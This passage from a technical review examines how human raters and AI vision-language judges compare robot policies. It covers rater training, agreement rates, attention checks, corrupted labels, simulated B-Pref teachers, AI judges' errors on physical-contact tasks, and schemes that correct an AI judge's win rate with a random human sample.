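- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate a clip's score under one rule, then practised on sets of six pairs with feedback. The main questions also named the rule, for example by asking which path had the highest "score so far".
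- **Rewording.** The question "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

The last column shows how often the answers matched the intended rule:

| Change | Intended rule | People (changed / control) | Match, control → changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% → 75.3% |
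| Showing the numbers | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% |
| Rewording | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% → 68.7% |
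| Rewording, game with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% → 69.4% |
| Rewording, game with tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% → 61.2% |

Showing the numbers and training in the same game worked for both rules. For partial return only, training also carried over to a new game and rewording had a significant effect. The significance tests treat every answer as independent, but in most experiments about 500 answers came from ten people per group, so the smaller effects are less certain than they appear.

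The version with a new game is the most realistic, because organisers who could already calculate the right answers in their own task wouldn't need raters. Participants trained on the van game, then judged a spaceship in a game with different rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think the regret training failed to carry over because it tired people. Participants trained in regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), while those trained in partial return rated it at 1.2. The regret group also felt less able to work out the score.

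Fatigue is a plausible explanation, but 2.4 is still near the easy end of the scale. The control group's answers already matched the regret rule 72.9% of the time, so there was also less room for improvement.

Following a rule more closely didn't always lead to a better result. The researchers learned a reward from each set of answers, then checked how well an agent trained on that reward performed. In most experiments, the changed answers led to good performance more often than the control answers. But in the original game, people trained to follow partial return produced worse rewards than people with no such training, even though their answers fitted the rule much better. The researchers attribute this to limits on what partial return can reveal, even when people follow it perfectly.

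### Does this change the preferences it is meant to measure?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people turn their values into answers, without changing the values themselves. They draw this distinction in reply to the objection that organisers who train people to answer in a certain way are no longer measuring what those people want. For example, a household can dislike spills just as much after learning to judge a robot's decisions instead of its luck.

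They also address a narrower worry, that participants came to understand the game's rewards better. All the participants whose answers they used had passed a comprehension test. If one group had merely understood the rewards better, its answers should have fitted both rules best, but each group's answers fitted its own rule best. This reply is mostly convincing, but people trained in regret also matched partial return slightly better than the control group did, so better understanding may explain a little of the effect.

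The experiments can't settle the main objection because the researchers told participants what everything was worth, so participants had no preferences of their own for the training to distort. People also seem willing to follow a rule they don't fully accept. When asked how often they agreed with the rule, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people trained in partial return averaged 4.2 in the original game, while those trained in regret averaged 6.3.

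Rewording a question can also have an unintended effect. In the game with tunnels, asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to move answers towards the change in expected return. It had no significant effect on that, but it moved answers significantly towards regret.

The usual question isn't neutral either, since even people without any training gave answers in the van game that were much closer to regret than to partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would train an AI system.

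The wording of the question may determine whether the varying or the gentle policy wins, so the organisers should decide which judgment they need before they see any results. They could also ask a separate group the plain question and check whether the same policy wins.

### How often raters agree

de Heuvel and colleagues' study also gives a rough measure of how consistent people are with themselves. Each of the 31 participants judged the same 25 pairs of paths in all three views, for a total of 2,325 answers. A person's answers in two different views matched 67% to 69% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

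If every pair were equally hard, a 69% match rate would mean that a person picks their usual favourite about 81% of the time (0.81² + 0.19² ≈ 0.69). The researchers conclude that the view affects people's preferences. But nobody judged the same pair twice in the *same* view, so some, and possibly most, of the mismatches could be ordinary inconsistency.

The study also reports large differences between participants. For the comparison between virtual reality and the view from above, the standard deviation across people was 9.6 percentage points, but with only 25 pairs per person, chance alone would produce about 9. For the two video views, it was 14.2 points, which is harder to explain by chance.

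In Computer Agent Arena, where people compare computer-using agents, the chance-corrected agreement between different people was 0.72. This corresponds to a raw agreement of 86% if nobody chose a tie, or 81% if people chose the first agent, the second agent and a tie equally often. Agreement in BrowserArena also depended heavily on whether ties counted.

On the scale used in Computer Agent Arena, the robot-path figure is only about 0.35 to 0.4. An agreement rate depends on how different the options are as well as on the people judging them, so this figure doesn't mean that people are worse at judging robots. De Heuvel and colleagues had removed every path with a collision, so participants chose between two acceptable routes, while computer agents often fail outright.

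The same caution applies to comparisons with text, which are fair only if people judge pairs of similar difficulty, with the same answer options and the same way of counting ties. A comparison with the robot-path figure would also require people to judge each text twice in different formats, which is not how researchers usually measure agreement.

### Checks during collection

The simplest check of raters' consistency is to ask some questions twice. The organisers should swap the two clips the second time, because a rater who always clicks on the left will look perfectly consistent if the order stays the same. Ten repeats per person are too few to grade individuals, since someone who is consistent 80% of the time could easily score anywhere from 60% to 100%. But they are enough to estimate the average consistency of 30 raters, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

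Attention tests use pairs with an obvious answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues always ended with a pair in which one van hit a sheep, the worst event in the game. They removed anyone who ever preferred a collision or who scored low on a comprehension test. In the main training and rewording experiments, these filters removed 52 of 109 participants. Someone clicking at random has a 50% chance of passing one attention test but only a 3% chance of passing five.

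Strict filters can also make groups less comparable. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people in the control group, 9 of 19 in the partial-return group, and 1 of 11 in the regret group. The regret training may have helped people understand the game, or that group may have been better by chance.

When people are judging by their own tastes, a test of whether they were watching should have a factual answer, such as "Which robot dropped the cup?" A test that asks which robot they prefer might remove someone with unusual but genuine preferences.

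In the van game's training experiment, raters could answer "can't tell". Untrained participants did so for about 5% of pairs, while those who had learned a rule did so for 1% to 2%. The researchers discarded these answers, which makes sense for testing a rule. Organisers choosing a policy should at least count them, as they would "no difference" answers.

Blinding prevents raters from favouring a policy because of its name. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, describes RoboArena's comparisons as double-blind. In *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026), ten people compared robot clips from two methods without knowing which method had produced each clip. For each of 11 tasks, the researchers took 15 clips from each method and paired them at random three times, so that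 every clip appeared equally often and no pair was repeated.

Participants answered on a scale from −100 to 100, with 0 for no preference. The new method won 69.7% of all comparisons and 80.4% of those without a tie, so about 13% were ties. The researchers used only clips of successful runs. That is reasonable for comparing how well the robot moves, but organisers who chose a policy this way could pick one that fails half the time without knowing it.

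### Dealing with wrong answers afterwards

Some wrong answers will get through any set of checks. If a fixed share of answers is flipped at random, the better policy stays ahead, but its lead shrinks. This table shows what happens to a true win rate of 70%, using Hoeffding's inequality as before:

| Answers flipped | Observed win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 47 |
| 16% | 63.6% | 100 |
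| 28% | 58.8% | 239 |
| 30% | 58% | 289 |

Researchers test their methods at similar error rates. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) used a program to simulate several users with different tastes, and altered 16% or 28% of its answers to imitate human mistakes.

*RoDiF* (Vatsa, Xie and Jin, 2026) uses the term *corrupted labels* for answers that the Bradley-Terry model can't account for, such as accidental clicks or answers from a rater who changes standards halfway through. It lists several existing remedies, including filtering out suspicious answers, adding artificial data, and using training formulas that react less strongly to any single answer. Its own method cautiously treats each answer as ruling out every version of the policy that disagrees with it.

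The cup policies show how one mistaken answer can lead organisers to the wrong policy. Suppose a household considers a spilled millilitre as bad as 2.2 seconds of waiting, which makes the steady policy best. The household prefers steady to fast, which rules out any figure below 1.6 seconds, and gentle to fast, which rules out any figure below 2. It then picks gentle over steady by mistake, which rules out any figure below 2.4, including the correct 2.2. Organisers who trust every answer will now choose the gentle policy.

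A simple cautious rule would discard a figure only after two answers contradict it. The range from 2 to 2.4 then remains possible despite the mistake, because only one answer contradicts it. If the household later picks steady over gentle twice, the rule discards every figure above 2.4. That leaves the steady policy as the choice, after two extra questions.

Vatsa and colleagues apply this idea to the parameters of the robot policies they fine-tune. Their method still performed well on long manipulation tasks when 30% of the answers were corrupted, and it requires no advance knowledge of the kinds of mistakes people make.

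These methods find answers that conflict with the others, so they would not have helped with the robot hand, where the misleading answers agreed with one another. To catch an error like that, someone has to look from another angle or check whether the object has left the table.

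## Simulated raters and AI judges

Researchers test most methods for choosing questions and learning from answers on a *simulated rater*, a program that answers according to a reward function they give it. Recently, they have also started using AI models that judge videos of behaviour without being given a reward function. Simulated raters save human time while researchers develop a method, and AI judges could save it when organisers choose a policy.

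### Why researchers use programs as raters

A simulated rater can answer thousands of questions in seconds. For the *B-Pref* benchmark, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) used six simulated raters, ran each experiment ten times with each rater, and allowed 2,000 questions per run in one task. At four seconds per answer, a person would need about 133 hours to answer the 120,000 questions allowed across that task's 60 runs.

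With a simulated rater, researchers can calculate how far the chosen policy falls short of the best one, because the rater's reward function determines which policy is best. They can't do this with a real household because nobody knows its true utility.

### B-Pref's simulated teachers

Before *B-Pref*, researchers usually simulated a perfect rater, who always picks the clip with the higher total reward. Lee and colleagues kept this rater, which they call the oracle, and made five versions with one fault each:

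| Simulated teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stochastic | Follows the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Refuses to answer if both clips score below a threshold |
| Equal | Says "equal" if the two totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the clip |

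All six come from one program. It first checks whether to skip the question, then whether to call the clips equal. Otherwise it applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the clips' weighted totals,

R = Σₜ γ^(H−t) rₜ

and finally flips the answer with probability ε. Here rₜ is the reward at step t and H is the number of steps in the clip. The myopic teacher has γ = 0.9, so a spill 20 steps before the end counts for only 12% as much as one in the last step.

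Lee and colleagues tested two methods of training a policy from comparisons, using two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. One method was an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method. Both worked fairly well with the oracle, skip and equal teachers, but often did poorly with the mistake and stochastic teachers. On the harder walking task, "equal" answers and skipped questions helped more than perfect answers. Later work has adopted these teachers, including *RIME* (2024), which uses them to test a method designed for noisy answers.

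The simulated faults are cruder than human ones. The mistake teacher is as likely to prefer a flooded kitchen to a dry one as it is to misjudge a close pair. Its mistakes are also independent, whereas a person who can't see a thin film of water on a pale floor will miss it every time. The program also doesn't get tired. In *B-Pref*, the best selection rules chose more pairs that the equal teacher couldn't separate, and judging those pairs might wear out a person.

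The stochastic teacher's error rate depends on the units of the reward. Suppose a household values the fast cup policy at −20 and the gentle one at −30, measured in seconds of waiting. With β = 1, a simulated household picks the worse policy about once in 22,000 answers. If the researchers measure the same utilities in minutes, with β still at 1, it picks the worse policy 46% of the time. The value of β therefore indicates little about how closely a simulated rater resembles a human unless someone has fitted it to human answers.

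### When the rater follows the method's own formula

A simulated rater can make a method look better than it is by answering with the formula that the method assumes. Suppose a method has to find out which of two policies a household prefers, and the utilities differ by 1. It assumes β = 3 and stops once it is 99% sure, which happens when one policy is two answers ahead. These are the results with a simulated rater who matches the assumption and with a household whose true β is 1:

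| Rater | Average number of questions | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, β = 3 | 2.2 | 99.8% |
| Household, β = 1 | 3.3 | 88% |

To be 99% sure with this household, the method would have to keep asking until one policy led by five answers, which takes about 11 questions on average. Reporting only the first row would make the method look about five times as efficient as it could be in that home.

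A method can do poorly even when the simulated rater follows the formula that the method assumes. Both methods in *B-Pref* assume the Bradley-Terry model, and both struggled with the stochastic teacher, which follows it exactly. But such a test can't show how a method performs when the formula is wrong. Similarly, PASTEL's simulated users judged policies by the same four features that the algorithm used, so those tests can't show how it performs when users care about other features.

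Researchers can make the test harder by generating answers with one response model and learning from them with another, as Knox and colleagues did with regret and partial return. They would still have to guess which model to generate the answers with so that they resemble people's.

### The same method with programs and with people

In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms on 50 comparisons answered by a program, then repeated two of the tasks with ten people, who each answered 50 comparisons per task. The program based its answers on the probability that an expert policy gave to each action. Because of how they had trained the expert, that probability reflects the action's *advantage*, or how much better it is than the policy's usual behaviour. PAWS assumes that raters add up advantages over a clip, so the program judged clips by the same quantity that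 the method is designed to learn.

These are the success rates of the trained policies:

| Method | Button, program | Button, people | Door, program | Door, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recorded behaviour | 69% | 44.7% | 48% | 73.6% |
| Preference Transformer | 71% | 55.2% | 62% | 76.9% |
| PAWS, simpler version | 82% | 56.2% | 65% | 86.0% |

With human answers instead of simulated ones, PAWS's success rate was 26 percentage points lower on the button task and 21 points higher on the door task. The imitation baseline's success rate shifted by similar amounts in the same directions, so most of the change probably has little to do with how well PAWS learns from people. PAWS's lead over the baseline fell from 13 points to 11.5 on the button task and from 17 to 12.4 on the door task.

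The simulated test correctly predicted that PAWS helps, but it predicted the size of its lead over other methods poorly. The lead over Preference Transformer, an earlier method, shrank from 11 points to 1 on the button task and grew from 3 to 9 on the door task. Some of these figures are uncertain by 6 points or more, and one by 15, so chance could explain much of these changes.

Zintgraf and colleagues' rankings and *CRED*'s random questions also looked better in simulation than with people, because neither simulation accounted for the effort of answering.

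### Models that compare videos

A *vision-language model* takes images or video together with text and answers in words. Organisers can show it two runs and ask which is better, without writing a reward first. Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *R2S-Eval*, used such models to rank six policies for a two-armed humanoid robot on seven tasks, such as stacking blocks:

1. They built a simulator that matches the real robot, objects and cameras, and trained a version of each policy in it.
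2. They recorded 200 simulated runs per policy and task.
3. A vision-language model described each run, including how smooth it was, how far it got, and what contact it made.
4. The model compared the descriptions of two runs of the same task and had to pick one.
5. A Bradley-Terry model turned the answers into a ranking.

Three people judged 200 pairs of videos, and eight vision-language models agreed with their majority answer on 88.5% to 93% of pairs. These eight figures average 90.9%, although the paper reports 91.9%. On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, the average was 82.9%.

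These are good results, but many of the pairs were probably easy. On the real robot, three of the policies succeeded in 54% to 66% of trials and the other three in 2% to 7%, so most pairs contained one strong policy and one weak one. Six of the eight models ranked one pair of neighbouring policies in the wrong order, apparently the top two. This is weak evidence against the models, because those two policies were only three successes apart in 140 real trials each.

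According to the survey *No Free Checker*, agreement rates like these leave out the error rate of the people whose judgments serve as the reference, the margin of error (about 4 percentage points for a 91% rate based on 200 pairs), and the kind of video. One judge in the survey was eight points less accurate on video generated by an AI model than on real recordings of the same tasks. That gap matters for work such as *OSCAR* (2026), which generates videos of what a robot would do and has GPT-5 decide whether the robot succeeds. GPT-5 matched the human verdict on 78 of 100 clips, but those clips were real recordings.

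AI judges, like many people, seem to be better at comparing than at scoring. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) reports that a judge's scores often contradict its own choices between pairs, and that the choices are closer to human judgment.

### Where AI judges fail

The hardest cases to judge depend on physical contact. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) collected 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources and asked 13 models whether each attempt had succeeded. It measured *balanced accuracy*, which averages a model's accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. Models did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved, but none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where a peg might stop just short of its hole.

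When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to label the robot's attempt a success. Longer reasoning didn't fix this, and wrong answers tended to include more reasoning than right ones. Cropping the video to the part that showed the outcome raised the best model's score by about 2 points. Models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than nearly all the general-purpose ones.

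AI judges also describe events that never happened. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, showed Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 a video of a robot failing to open a drawer. The model scored the attempt 5 out of 5 and, when asked to describe the video, wrote that the gripper had closed around the handle and pulled. It gave 2 out of 5 to a run in which the drawer did open. In *R2S-Eval*, the AI judge compares written descriptions, so an invented grasp would enter the comparison directly.

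*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) asked four models to classify what had happened in 200 runs from each of three policies. The best average accuracy was 51.6%. Some models reported an attempted grasp in more than half of the runs where the gripper had touched nothing. Accuracy also varied by policy. Gemini 3.1 correctly classified 63.1% of one policy's runs but only 43.8% of another's.

That variation is a serious problem for choosing a policy. *No Free Checker* argues that a judge's errors average out when it is used only for ranking, but this requires the errors to affect every policy equally. Suppose two policies each succeed half the time, and the judge recognises every success. If it also mistakes 40% of the first policy's failures for successes, but only 10% of the second's, their apparent success rates are 70% and 55%. Watching more runs makes the organisers more certain that the first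 policy is better, even though both succeed equally often.

A judge's accuracy can also change from one laboratory to another. *RoboReward* tested 22 models on 2,831 human-checked runs, scored from 1 to 5. GPT-5's scores were off by an average of 0.28 points on one laboratory's recordings and 1.37 on another's. Organisers therefore need to test a judge on their own robot and camera set-up. None of these tests included newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

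*RoboReward* also compared human and AI judgments by training a real robot arm on each. The person marked every run as a success or a failure, and the models scored it from 1 to 5. The trained policies then had 20 trials per task:

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B, trained for this purpose | 50% | 80% |
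| Person | 75% | 90% |

A judge that is too unreliable for training may still be able to pick out the worst policies in a fixed pool, because training requires a more reliable judge than selection does.

### Sharing the work between people and models

Organisers could let a model answer the easy comparisons and send the rest to people. They could identify the hard ones by running the model twice on each pair of videos, swapping the order the second time. In *R2S-Eval*, the models chose the same video both times in 91.5% of cases, and tended to choose whichever came first when two runs were nearly tied. At that rate, people would have to answer only about 85 of 1,000 comparisons, those on which the model's two answers differed. At 44 seconds each, this would take them about one hour, compared with 12 hours for all 1,000.

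Some errors would get past this check. If the model disagrees with people on 9% of pairs, about 90 of the 1,000 answers are wrong by their standard. An answer that depends on the order is probably wrong about half the time, which accounts for some 43 of them. The organisers accept the other 47 or so without human review.

Those 47 do little damage if they are scattered at random. But suppose the model can't detect water on a pale floor. It will pick the fast cup policy over the gentle one in either order, because the fast run looks just as clean and takes a third of the time. The scheme will class every such pair as easy, so no person will look at it. A household that would choose the gentle policy to avoid spills will then get the fast one.

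Adding more AI judges won't necessarily make an evaluation more reliable. *Remembering What Matters for Long-Horizon Robotic World Models* (2026) warns that judges given the same evidence and scoring instructions may make the same errors, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. *ROOT* (2026), which searches for rewards that produce a requested style of movement, takes more precautions. Its final judges are different models from the one that guides the search, and they see three camera views along with facts from the simulator. People also compare some of the videos separately.

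Human checks can also lose their independence. The people who checked the labels in *RoboReward* saw GPT-5 mini's reasons for accepting each one. GPT-5 mini then ranked second of 22 models on the benchmark, well ahead of the smaller Qwen3-VL 8B, but it was slightly behind that model on the part where the scores originally came from RoboArena's human evaluators. This doesn't prove that the labels favour GPT-5 mini, but people who check a judge should answer before they see what it said.

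A safer scheme gives people a *random* sample of all the comparisons, including those the model finds easy. The organisers can then correct the model's win rate by the average difference on that sample:

corrected win rate = model's rate on all pairs + (people's rate − model's rate on the sample)

*No Free Checker* describes SureSim, a method that uses the same idea to correct simulated trials with a few real ones. Suppose the model picks the fast policy over the gentle one in 62% of 2,000 comparisons. On a random 200 of these, the model picks the fast policy 61% of the time and people pick it 48% of the time. The corrected rate is 62 + (48 − 61) = 49%, so the fast policy is no longer ahead.

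How much human work this saves depends on how often the model agrees with people. With unlimited model answers and two evenly matched policies, if the model agrees with people 91% of the time, 200 human answers give about the same precision as 550 would without the model. At 83% agreement, they give only about the same precision as 290. Organisers can also send hard pairs to people, as long as they calculate the correction from the random sample alone.

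The corrected rate is only as accurate as the human answers. If people watch the same video as the model and neither can see the water, both will prefer the fast policy and the correction will be close to zero. For the sampled runs, someone should also check the floor for water.
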